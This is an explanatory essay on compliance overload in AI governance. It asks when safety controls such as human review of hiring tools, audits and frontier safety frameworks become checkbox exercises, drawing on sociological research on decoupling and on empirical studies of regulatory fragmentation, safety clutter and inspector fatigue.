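# Compliance overload and whether AI safety controls become checkbox exercises

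## What is a safety control, and what is a checkbox exercise?

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence increasingly manage its risks as they already manage privacy, bribery and fraud, with written policies, staff training, audits, certificates and published commitments. This work often falls to compliance departments that are already responsible for many other rules. Supporters expect it to catch dangerous or unfair systems before they do damage, while critics expect it to produce little more than paperwork. Anjella Shirkhanloo, a privacy lawyer at the software company Alteryx, wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many organizations treat AI governance as a "compliance checkbox", documenting the risks at one point in time and relying on a fixed policy while the system keeps changing. A related worry is compliance overload, when an organization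 has more requirements than the people responsible can carry out carefully.

### The basic terms

A safety control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. One example is a pre-release test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. A checkbox exercise is a control that people carry out and record but that cannot change any decision or outcome. If the company would release the chatbot regardless of the result, the test is a checkbox exercise, even if the testers are skilled.

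A compliance program is the staff, policies, training, records and checks an organization uses to meet its legal and contractual duties. A bank's program might include a register of every AI model it uses and a course for the loan officers who work with them. In the United States, a compliance program can count in a company's favor at sentencing. To qualify under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013), the company must design, implement and enforce the program so that it is "generally effective" in preventing and detecting crime. In September 2024, the Justice Department added AI to the factors prosecutors weigh when judging these programs, according to a department official's speech published by the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

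In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks whether an organization does what a rule or its own policy requires. In a bias audit of a hiring tool, for instance, the auditor may divide the rate at which the tool selects women by the rate at which it selects men. An American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80% as unacceptable, although Kaya and Bogers (2026) warn in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that what counts as acceptable depends on context.

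A management system standard sets requirements for how an organization runs its processes, not for how well its product performs. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international one for AI. Certification is an outside body's statement that an organization meets a standard within a stated scope. For example, a software company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could cover its customer-service chatbot but not the tool that ranks its job applicants.

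A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organization that evaluates such models, counted twelve companies that had published one. In the version of its framework that METR excerpted, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

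### One control, from its aim to the boardroom

Suppose an employer receives thousands of applications, buys a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green, and requires a person to approve the results. The approval is meant to prevent anyone from losing a job because of the model's errors or biases. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that researchers found significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants in data from hiring tools in actual use.

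The written policy is already narrower than the aim. It requires a hiring manager to review every score before a rejection goes out, but a manager who reviews one file at a time cannot see that the tool rejects one group more often than another. What the manager should look for is also unsettled. The legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. It is unclear whether an employer's reviewer must adopt the tool maker's idea of fairness.

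Daily practice can drift away from the policy. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from over 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). Most of them thought that their tools supported decisions and that people made them. A case study in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections fully automated in law, even though a person clicks to confirm them, so the employer owes the candidates further safeguards. The employers had volunteered to talk, and the ICO did not audit them. It also studied processes rather than outcomes (*Key findings*), so the evidence is good on how review decays but doesn't show how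 many people were harmed.

A reviewer can easily leave a record of a review without examining the case carefully. The software stores a name and a time beside each rejection, so a two-second glance leaves the same entry as a ten-minute reading. For this reason the regulator's guidance, ICO's *Human review*, calls for a log of every case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. It also calls for a caseload small enough to allow proper attention.

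Months later an auditor draws a sample of the entries. How much the auditor can learn from it depends on the test. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, distinguishes two kinds of effectiveness in its *Auditing Standard 5*, now numbered AS 2201. A control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if such people do operate it as designed. The board also ranks the tests from least to most evidence: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. An auditor who inspects the employer's log will find a manager's name beside every rejection, but one who judges fifty red files afresh may find people who deserved an interview.

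What an audit finds also depends on which decisions the auditor reviews. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing a random 5% of decisions found about 6% of the candidates harmed by bias, while reviewing the 5% with the largest estimated bias found 55%.

Finally, the board of directors reads only that managers reviewed all automated rejections and the audit found no exceptions. This may be true, but the people who write such summaries can also have reasons to leave out their doubts. *The Governance Illusion*, a former employee's account of a large Australian bank, describes years of frameworks, committees and reports, after which the banking regulator had yet to see significant improvement in how the bank managed non-financial risk. Consultants partly blamed a "good news culture" that hid problems from decision-makers. This is one insider's account,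 and it concerns risk management in general, but such a culture would hide problems in a report about AI in the same way.

### Four different failures

People who complain of box-ticking may have any of four things in mind.

Sometimes nobody performs the control, as when an employer promises that a person will review rejections but its software sends them automatically. The ICO saw signs that some managers did not intervene on low-scoring candidates. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. This is a failed control only where the employer had promised human review.

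The manager who glances at a red score and clicks performs the control, but without thought. Sociologists call both this and the missing review "policy-practice decoupling", a gap between what the policy says and what people do. Thoughtless review is harder to prove than a missing review. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expert testimony is for now the only viable way to show that a reviewer gave in to automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's advice.

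A control can also be performed diligently and still not reduce the risk, which sociologists call means-ends decoupling. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants in twelve pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant did well at a task or repaid more of a loan. One group worked alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate. Its members still followed the advice as often as the people with the fair AI did, and their choices reflected the AI's discrimination.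 Participants did override the AI, including the fair one, when its advice went against their own preferences, so inattention doesn't explain the result very well. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

The last failure is fabrication, where the record describes work that never took place. In 2026 the clearest accusation of this kind concerned Delve, a start-up that sells automated compliance. In *Delve*, an anonymous group of former customers called DeepDelver alleged that the company had given clients invented evidence of board meetings and tests. The group examined 494 SOC 2 reports (outside auditors' reports on a company's security controls) and counted 493 as nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to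 Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

These failures need different remedies. A lighter caseload may help the hurried manager, but it won't fix a careful review that looks at the wrong thing. A forged record requires an investigation.

### The rules that fall on one organization

Delve's own sales page on AWS Marketplace gives an idea of how many regimes a compliance team may have to serve at once. It offers help with SOC 2, HIPAA, GDPR, ISO 27001, PCI-DSS, HITRUST, FedRAMP, ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and with filling out customers' security questionnaires. Which of these apply depends on the organization's business and on where it operates. Typical loads look like this:

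| Source of the demand | Frontier AI developer | Bank or hospital that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | GDPR in Europe; California Consumer Privacy Act | GDPR; HIPAA for American health data |
| Security | SOC 2; ISO 27001; FedRAMP for sales to the US government | PCI-DSS for card payments; HITRUST in health care |
| Sector rules | Few of its own, but customers pass theirs on by contract | Fair-lending law and bank supervision; medical-device and patient-safety rules |
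| AI instruments | EU AI Act and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice; California's SB 53; ISO/IEC 42001; NIST AI Risk Management Framework | EU AI Act; ISO/IEC 42001; NIST AI Risk Management Framework; New York City's Local Law 144 when hiring there |
| Customers and partners | Security and AI questionnaires from business customers | Questionnaires from partners, and the bank's or hospital's own checks on AI vendors |

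The rows overlap. A European bank's human review of loan refusals can serve as a privacy safeguard under Article 22 of the GDPR and as human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, and internal auditors may want to see it as well. The compliance team may therefore have to document the same review three times.

### What would change without the control?

An organization can test whether a control is a checkbox exercise by asking what removing it would change in the organization's decisions, the incidents it suffers, or the behavior of the AI system. American prosecutors already ask something close to this. Justice Department guidance, reproduced in Miller & Chevalier's *ECCP September 2024 Redline Updates* (2024), directs them to consider whether a company has tested its improved controls to show that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct. The department also asks what baseline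 of human decision-making the company uses to assess its AI, according to a list of questions printed by the National Law Review.

The online lender LendingClub picked some borrowers at random for verification by staff, so *Second Opinions* could compare people with identical credit profiles who did and did not have a human review. Review led to significantly higher interest rates, and the reviewers' adjustments helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's predictions. The review was not a checkbox exercise, because without it the lender would have charged different prices and known less about its borrowers. Still, some changes may not have been improvements. The study leaves open the possibility that reviewers also raised rates out of caution, to protect themselves or because they were unsure of the AI.

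Evidence from hiring is mixed on whether human review reduces an AI's bias. Kaya and Bogers analyzed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could work through an AI's list of candidates or skip it. The AI alone produced the least gender-balanced lists, and recruiters who assessed its suggestions and then searched further themselves produced the most balanced. Recruiters chose which jobs to use the AI for, so the groups of jobs may have differed from the start, and Kaya works for Jobindex. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with a simulated AI. Without the AI, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favored its preferred group up to 90% of the time, so removing the human would have changed little. The settings may explain some of the gap between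 the studies. Jobindex's recruiters are professionals and don't see candidates' names or gender, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants saw signals of race on the résumés and had four minutes to choose three of five candidates.

The test is harder to apply to a control that seldom acts. A reviewer who overturns nothing in a year may not be paying attention, or may be overseeing a good model. Engineers at an AI developer may fix a dangerous model early because they know it will face a release test. The release test then never blocks anything, even though it prompted the fix. A low count of interventions therefore proves little by itself. An organization needs a case in which the control should make a difference, and it can create one. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organization gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that they are exercising real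 judgment.

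## Why do organizations adopt rules they do not follow?

An employer that tests its reviewers with misleading files may discover that its human review does not work. It must then fix the review or keep relying on a safeguard it knows is weak. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that organizations often have good reason not to check whether their safeguards work, because a rule can bring many of its benefits whether or not anyone follows it.

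### What an organization gains from a rule on paper

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), the classic sociology paper on this question, challenged a theory going back to Max Weber that formal structure spread because it was the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. Formal structure means the departments, policies and procedures an organization has on paper. Researchers who studied organizations up close kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to control much. If formal structure often failed to control the work, its spread needed another explanation.

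The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt such rules to gain legitimacy. People share ideas about what a properly run organization contains, such as a personnel department or a safety program. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without checking the results, though a myth in this sense may be true. An organization gains trust, money and protection from blame by having the expected parts, and looks negligent without them. A building's owner, for instance, needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Similarly, a manager whose plan has failed can point to economic forecasts as proof of prudence, even if nobody read or believed them.

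Organizations fail to follow rules they have adopted partly because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources conflict. An organization loses support if it refuses a rule, and discredits itself if it openly admits the rule doesn't fit. According to Meyer and Rowan, the stable solution is to decouple, which means keeping the formal structure while people do the work as they see fit. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid data on results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which count patients treated and try to ignore cure rates. People in the organization assume that everyone else is acting competently and in good faith. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and trustees also accept credentials at face value, much as a board of directors may accept a report that managers reviewed every automated rejection.

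Organizations can decouple their formal rules from their daily work without committing fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly commit themselves to an organization also work to make things run properly behind the scenes, and they took no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall. They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, for example, but it is much harder for them to show that a high school graduate was poorly educated. The article is theoretical, offering six propositions and ways to test them but no data of its own.

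In later fieldwork, *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Managers faked compliance where outsiders knew much less than the firm did, and muddled through where outsiders wanted incompatible things. An AI developer can easily be in both positions, since it knows its models far better than the public does and answers to customers, regulators and investors who want different things.

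### How a policy becomes proof in court

The sociologist of law Lauren Edelman asked what happens when the rule is a vague statute. Her 1992 article "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" started from the US Civil Rights Act, according to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work from the podcast Talking About Organizations. The act prohibited discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what compliance meant.

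*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies to show that they took antidiscrimination law seriously. Many gave the new offices no real authority over how managers hired and fired. As these structures spread, managers and lawyers came to equate them with compliance. Lawyers assured clients that the structures would protect them, then cited the structures in court when an employee sued. Judges, most of whom had led organizations or represented large ones, began to treat the presence of a policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated. Other employers could learn from such rulings that a policy on paper was enough, so they had little reason to build anything stronger.

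Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity" because organizations shape the meaning of the law that regulates them. It rewards symbolic compliance, in which an organization adopts the visible forms a rule requires without changing the conduct it is meant to regulate.

The evidence comes from a random sample of 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) had used the same sample to show that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, meaning that they treated a structure as a sign of fairness without seriously examining whether it was adequate. District court judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. In one New York case, the employer's policy required a woman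 to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. The court acknowledged the flaw but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

Krieger and colleagues found that each structure a judge accepted without examining it was associated with a drop of about two thirds in the odds that the employee would win anything. A structure the judge examined and found adequate was associated with a drop of about 70%, so employers did nearly as well with an unexamined policy as with one found adequate. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees.

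The researchers could not tell whether the policies persuaded the judges, or whether judges who had already decided for the employer cited the policies to justify their decision. The same association appeared when they looked only at rulings in which the law forbade judges to draw inferences against the employee, which counts somewhat against deliberate rationalization. They also did not measure whether the structures worked, so some of the policies that judges accepted without scrutiny may have been good ones. According to earlier research they cite, agreements with specific hiring and promotion goals, for which the government held employers accountable, increased the numbers of women and minority managers, while diversity training had little effect.

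The EU AI Act's standard for human oversight is unsettled, which leaves companies similar room to interpret it. If courts came to accept a reviewer's presence as proof of oversight, a company could cite the manager's click beside each rejected candidate as a legal defense. The US Justice Department, by contrast, considers whether a company has tested its controls, which gives companies a reason to check that they work.

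### Following the rule and missing the goal

Meyer and Rowan described organizations that outsiders seldom inspected closely. Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that this had changed. Demands for accountability and transparency now push organizations to follow their own policies on a growing range of subjects. Sociologists had mostly studied the gap between policy and practice, and Bromley and Powell thought this had led them to overlook a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. For example, a company may train every engineer in AI ethics and keep accurate attendance records without knowing whether the course has changed any of its products.

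Organizations still try to monitor and evaluate such activities. Bromley and Powell expected that organizations doing this would develop more complicated internal structures, remain in perpetual reform, and often divert resources from their core goals.

In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) used voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade to argue that strict enforcement may even make the goal harder to reach. He called a field opaque when observers struggle to identify what people are doing, connect it to outcomes, and measure the results. He traced opacity to complex causes, practices that differ from place to place, and conduct that outsiders cannot see. Under these conditions, some adopters don't understand what the standard requires, and others only pretend to comply. The standard-setter therefore writes concrete, uniform rules, backs them with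 rewards and inspections, and teaches everyone the same "best practices".

These measures improve compliance but suit the problem badly, because a uniform rule ignores local differences and a narrow one can solve one problem by creating another. Fairtrade's ban on child labor is easy to state and inspect, but many small farmers told critics of the scheme that enforcing it could reduce a family's income, and with it the children's chances of going to school. Wijen concluded that closing the gap between policy and practice may widen the gap between means and ends, and vice versa. He thought designers could reduce, but not eliminate, this trade-off by considering the whole system when they write the main rules, getting adopters to care about the goal itself, and allowing special rules for particular settings.

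Wijen's *Trade-offs in the adoption of sustainability standards* extends the point to fields including health care, education and financial stability. His argument is conceptual, and the Fairtrade cases illustrate it but don't show how often strict rules backfire. Farmers may also have their own reasons to object to an inspection. Studies that measured the effects of certificates have found results ranging from clear benefits to none.

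### Work made fit for audit

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave reasons to doubt that inspection closes the gap between policy and practice. The book studies how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to universities, hospitals and environmental management. Auditors cannot recheck everything a large organization does, so they came to examine the organization's own system of checks and to infer from a sound system that the work was sound. Power called this the "control of control". For example, a hospital's auditor may check that the hospital has a procedure for assessing treatments and keeps records of using it, without ever assessing a treatment.

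The organization must then have written procedures, measurable targets and records for the auditor to examine, whether or not these capture what matters in the work. Power thought that organizations could respond in two ways. Some set up a unit to deal with the auditors while everyone else works as before, which is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. In others the audit "colonizes" the work, as when academics choose what to research and where to publish with the next assessment in mind. People in these organizations do comply, because they have changed what they do, but the changes may have made their work worse.

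For example, a hiring manager who must type a reason for every decision could have less time to read applications and could reject the candidates whose rejection is easiest to justify in writing. Power's book interprets British institutions and does not measure how often audits distort work in this way. Some records are worth keeping even if they distort the work. If reviewers never overrode the AI, nobody could find out without a log of overrides.

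### Which gap is the greater danger for AI safety?

When nobody monitors a simple control, such as a rule that a person must approve automated rejections, the main risk is that the employer adopts the rule but doesn't follow it. An employer that wants to follow it knows roughly how.

A developer can test for dangerous capabilities exactly as its policy requires and still not know whether its model is dangerous. Suppose it tests whether a new chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon and gets no useful help. The model may lack the knowledge, or the testers may not have found the requests that would elicit it. Even an accurate result applies only to the test conditions, and customers may later connect the model to other software or use it in ways that nobody tried. All the sources of opacity that Wijen lists are present here, because harm has many interacting causes, companies use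 the same model very differently, and outsiders see little of how developers work.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drawing on the study of industrial disasters. They regard safety as a property of a whole system, including its users and the organization around it, and argue that good scores on safety benchmarks are necessary but not enough to establish it. They call audits and documentation that focus on the model "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They cite a health-care model that used past spending as a measure of medical need when selecting patients for extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but the model systematically underestimated Black patients' needs because Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions. A reviewer who checked only whether the developers had considered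 bias would have missed this problem.

AI safety therefore seems more exposed to means-ends decoupling, at least for the most serious risks, and the exposure should grow as regulators and customers get better at checking that companies follow their own policies. This kind of failure is also harder to notice, because a company's records can all be accurate even if its controls don't make its models safer. The tests are still useful, since a model that gives working instructions for a weapon is clearly dangerous, even if a pass would have proved little. Uncertain measurement also makes it easier for companies to neglect their policies, because outsiders who cannot tell a good test from a poor one cannot tell whether the testers took care.

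### When a rule on paper becomes real

An ignored rule can also come to govern practice, which sociologists call recoupling. In "From Ritual to Reality" (2010), András Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting method under outside pressure. Its officials kept allocating money by their own judgment. To keep up the appearance of compliance, the agency hired staff who understood the method and whose training and convictions favored it. Once these newcomers had gained enough numbers and influence, they put the method into practice.

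Similarly, safety researchers hired to make a company's published policy look credible may, a few years later, expect the company to keep its promises. That would not happen if the company gave the work to people with no stake in the policy, or if the researchers left before gaining any influence.

Tim Hallett's "The Myth Incarnate" (2010) describes a faster and rougher case of recoupling, in which practice was brought back into line with policy, at an American urban elementary school. The school had long claimed to hold teachers accountable but left them to run their own classrooms. A new principal, hired with a mandate to enforce accountability, began to monitor teaching closely and standardize it. Practice moved toward the policy, but teachers lost routines that had made sense of their work, which caused distress and open conflict. Recoupling here depended on a leader with authority, outside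 support and the will to inspect, and it did not establish whether the policy itself was good.

In "CSR as Aspirational Talk" (2013), an essay on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen made a more general case for promising more than an organization currently does. A company that publicly announces an ideal gives employees and critics a standard to hold it to, and may persuade itself to improve. If the public treated every gap between words and deeds as hypocrisy, companies would learn to promise only what they already do. Announcing an ideal works only while people take the words seriously enough to press for action, so a promise repeated for years without progress can produce cynicism. Meyer and Rowan had been more skeptical of promised reform, noting that an organization that says its proper structure lies in the future undermines its current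 one.

Tilcsik and Hallett each studied a single organization, and the essay on aspirational talk is an argument, so this literature shows how recoupling can happen but not how often it does. Much of the theory on the other side has the same limitation. In each case of recoupling, someone who had power or was gaining it wanted the rule to work.

### Can more governance mean less control?

All these theories allow that an empty rule might do no harm. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) goes further, proposing that growing regulation and increasingly complex AI can increase governance formalization while reducing governance control. Victor Frimpong, a lecturer at SBS Swiss Business School, uses "formalization" to mean visible structures such as committees and ethics policies, and "control" to mean the actual ability to decide how an AI system behaves and whether the organization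 uses it.

He describes four mechanisms. Authority fragments when a bank divides responsibility for an AI lending system among its technology, compliance, legal and data teams, and nobody clearly owns the decision. Organizations accumulate symbolic structures, such as an advisory committee that cannot veto anything. Control shifts to vendors when an organization buys AI and compliance tools that it cannot fully inspect but must still answer for. Finally, authority becomes paralyzed when staff who fear liability and are unsure who is in charge wait for one another during an incident.

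Six propositions follow, and Frimpong suggests what researchers could look for in each case:

| Proposition | Claim | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Regulatory pressure adds formal AI governance structures and spreads decision authority more thinly | Several committees, and no clear holder of a veto |
| P2 | Pressure expands symbolic structures without a matching gain in control | Ethics policies that nobody can enforce |
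| P3 | Reliance on outside AI weakens the link between accountability and control | No access to a vendor's model or training data |
| P4 | Layers of procedure make intervention slower and less coherent | Approvals that delay the response to an AI incident |
| P5 | Organizations with much formal governance but little concentrated authority are more likely to suffer inversion | Staff who cannot effectively override the AI |
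| P6 | Complex AI, dependence on vendors and weak internal authority strengthen the effect | High-risk AI from a vendor, with few technical overseers |

Frimpong distinguishes inversion, in which adding structure is itself a cause of the loss of control, from decoupling, in which the structure only becomes disconnected from the work. He also says that inversion concerns who has the authority to act on risks, while Power's later work on risk management concerned what organizations know about them.

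Frimpong proposes these relationships but does not test them. He calls the propositions exploratory, does not expect inversion in every organization, and does not argue against regulation. He advises managers to give oversight staff a real veto, technical access and a clear path for escalation, which are also formal structures. His hypothesis is therefore mainly an objection to rules that add reviewers without giving any of them power.

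Some of the propositions will be hard to test as they stand. P5 is nearly true by definition, because the combination that is supposed to produce inversion is almost the same as the sign a researcher would use to recognize it. P3 could hold without any regulation, since companies also buy AI because they cannot build it. A bank that sets up an AI committee while switching to a complicated vendor model will show more governance and less control, even if the committee has no effect on control. To separate the committee's effect from the model's, a researcher would need to compare similar firms, only some of which came under a new rule, and measure control before and after the rule, for example by how long each firm takes to switch off a faulty model.

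## Does adding requirements weaken the controls already in place?

Frimpong's hypothesis concerns who has the authority to stop an AI system. New requirements could also weaken old controls simply by taking up the time of the people who carry them out. A hospital's privacy officer who must also answer customers' questionnaires and keep a register of AI models has less time to check whether any of those models is harming patients.

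Complaints about compliance overload tend to mix three claims: that overlapping rules cost money, take time from safety work, and make checks less accurate. Researchers have measured the cost fairly well. Most of the evidence on lost time is testimony from the people who say they are losing it. The careful studies of accuracy come from restaurant kitchens and banks, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. Evidence of cost is also not evidence of weaker controls, because a company could pay a great deal for overlapping rules without becoming any less safe.

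### The price of answering to several agencies

In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) study what it costs American companies when several federal agencies oversee the same subject. They used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, into topics, and calculated how widely each topic was spread across agencies. They then scored each company by weighting the topics according to how much of its annual report dealt with each one. Financial companies score high because several agencies regulate each of the relatively few topics they deal with.

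The 2022 working paper estimates the size of the effects using 100 topics and data from 1994 to 2019. When a company's exposure to fragmented regulation rose by one standard deviation, its overhead costs the next year were higher by 3.8% of a standard deviation, or about one dollar for every hundred dollars of assets. Productivity was lower by 3.2% of a standard deviation and return on assets by almost 5%. The researchers compared companies in the same industry and year, and held constant the amount of regulation on each company's topics. That amount had no clear relationship with productivity but was associated with slower growth. All the effects were weaker where agencies wrote their documents jointly, which suggests that contradictory demands do more damage than repeated ones.

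These effects are modest, and some other change in the companies' circumstances could explain part of them. Sudden shifts in who regulates what would have made a stronger test, but the researchers found none large enough to study. They measured costs and growth rather than accidents or faults, and they caution that their results do not settle whether federal regulation works.

Companies facing more fragmentation also hired more people. The extra hiring costs shareholders money, but a safety team may welcome it if the new employees take over some of the paperwork.

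### Time spent on compliance

In August 2023 the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, asked companies and other organizations about overlapping cybersecurity rules. ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) covers 86 responses from respondents representing more than 15,000 businesses, states and other organizations. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group, reported that many heads of security spend from 30% to more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, wrote that "by some estimates" large multinationals may spend up to 40% of their cybersecurity budgets on submitting compliance reports. Insurers also complained about the pace of new laws, citing a count of 43 cybersecurity laws enacted by at least 25 states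 in 2022.

I would not put much weight on the percentages.

The council relied on feedback from security chiefs, and Marsh McLennan's wording leaves the source of its figure unclear. Many respondents were trade associations with an interest in lighter rules, and ONCD states that the summaries do not represent its own views. It is also hard to tell from the percentages what the compliance work displaced, because some work serves both purposes, as when a security chief tests the company's backups because an examiner will ask about them.

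Some of the testimony is harder to attribute to self-interest. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid, warned that duplicate requirements could divert resources from maintaining security to managing extra compliance work. A federal power agency complained that NERC accepts no other standard as equivalent to its own, even a more demanding one. Respondents were not simply asking for fewer rules. The electricity company Exelon asked for stronger security frameworks for its suppliers, although that would also have shifted some of the work to others.

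Safety researchers have studied a similar complaint on building sites and in other dangerous workplaces, and they call the problem "safety clutter". Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, trace the term to a 2018 paper by Rae and colleagues, who used it for paperwork, procedures, jobs and other activities that an organization justifies as safety measures but that don't make the work itself any safer. Some clutter is duplication, where several activities serve the same purpose. Some comes from applying a rule outside the setting it was meant for, as when office staff must follow the protocols for high-risk field work. The rest comes from specifying a simple practice in so much detail that it turns into paperwork.

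Clutter builds up because accidents give managers a reason to add requirements, but managers rarely have an occasion to ask which requirements no longer help. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes companies responding to a serious event with blanket requirements that then burden work where the risk is absent. Similarly, after a customer-service chatbot leaked private data, an AI company could require a full security review of every AI tool, including one that only suggests meeting times.

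Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with experienced construction safety staff and observed work at 11 active sites. Much of the clutter they found was waste inside an otherwise useful activity, such as a briefing that covers hazards the crew will not meet that day. They call this "conditional" clutter, because a better design would make the activity worthwhile. "Pure" clutter has little value however well people carry it out. One example is treating a low overall injury rate as a sign that serious injuries are unlikely. Another is an outdated policy that, in one safety coordinator's words, "does not match what we actually do now".

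This research shows that experienced people consider a good deal of safety work wasted, but it doesn't show that the waste causes accidents. Raheemy and colleagues say that a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence, and they warn that companies that cut too broadly may remove real protection. The rate of serious injuries in North American construction has stayed high despite decades of investment in safety management. Clutter might be one reason, but the investment may also have gone to the wrong hazards. The person filling in a form is also not always the best judge of its value. For example, a hiring manager may see no point in a log of overrides even if it is useful.

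### Do inspectors get worse as they do more?

Food inspections offer a rare chance to measure how workload affects the quality of a check. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, analyzed 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors. The inspections covered 3,399 restaurants, grocers and schools in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018). The study compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so the results do not simply reflect some inspectors being stricter or some establishments being dirtier.

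Inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations at an establishment for each hour they had already spent on inspections that day, according to the study's online supplement. At that rate, they would cite about 14% fewer after four hours of inspections. They also cited 5.0% fewer violations when a visit risked running past the usual end of their day. In their 2017 working paper, Ibanez and Toffel ruled out the explanation that inspectors leave the cleaner places until later.

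Fatigue and the wish to go home seem to affect inspections differently. Inspections were about 3% shorter for each hour the inspector had already worked that day, and inspectors also cited fewer violations per hour on site, which is consistent with fatigue. When a visit was likely to run late, inspectors finished about 4% faster but cited violations at about the same rate, so they seem to have stopped sooner without looking less carefully.

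The drop was smaller for the violations that contribute most directly to illness. Inspectors cited 2.86% fewer of these for each hour already worked, though this result is statistically weak, and the risk of running late had no detectable effect on them. Inspectors may protect the most important part of the job when time is short. An earlier inspection can also make a later one more thorough. For each additional violation at one establishment, inspectors cited about 1.7% more at the next. The article's headline estimate, that inspectors could detect 11% more violations, assumes that this effect doubles and that the schedule effects disappear, so it overstates the effect of fatigue alone.

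Ibanez and Toffel could count only the violations that inspectors recorded, not all the violations present. Their study also concerns the number of inspections in a day, while AI companies usually complain about the number of rules. Still, a compliance officer who reviews ten AI systems in an afternoon is doing similar work, and the later reviews may well suffer.

A check can become less effective with repetition over months as well as hours. Using Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010, Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than a repeat inspector did on a second visit. The new inspectors may have paid fresher attention, or the repeat inspectors may have grown lenient toward people they knew. Either explanation supports some overlap between regulators. Two regulators that send different people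 to examine the same AI system may find more problems than one regulator that sends the same person twice, though auditors whom the company pays have other reasons to be lenient.

### When more reports carry less information

Overload can also affect the people who receive the paperwork. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, who use the reports to decide what to investigate. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argued that heavy fines can make these reports less useful, even if every bank is honest.

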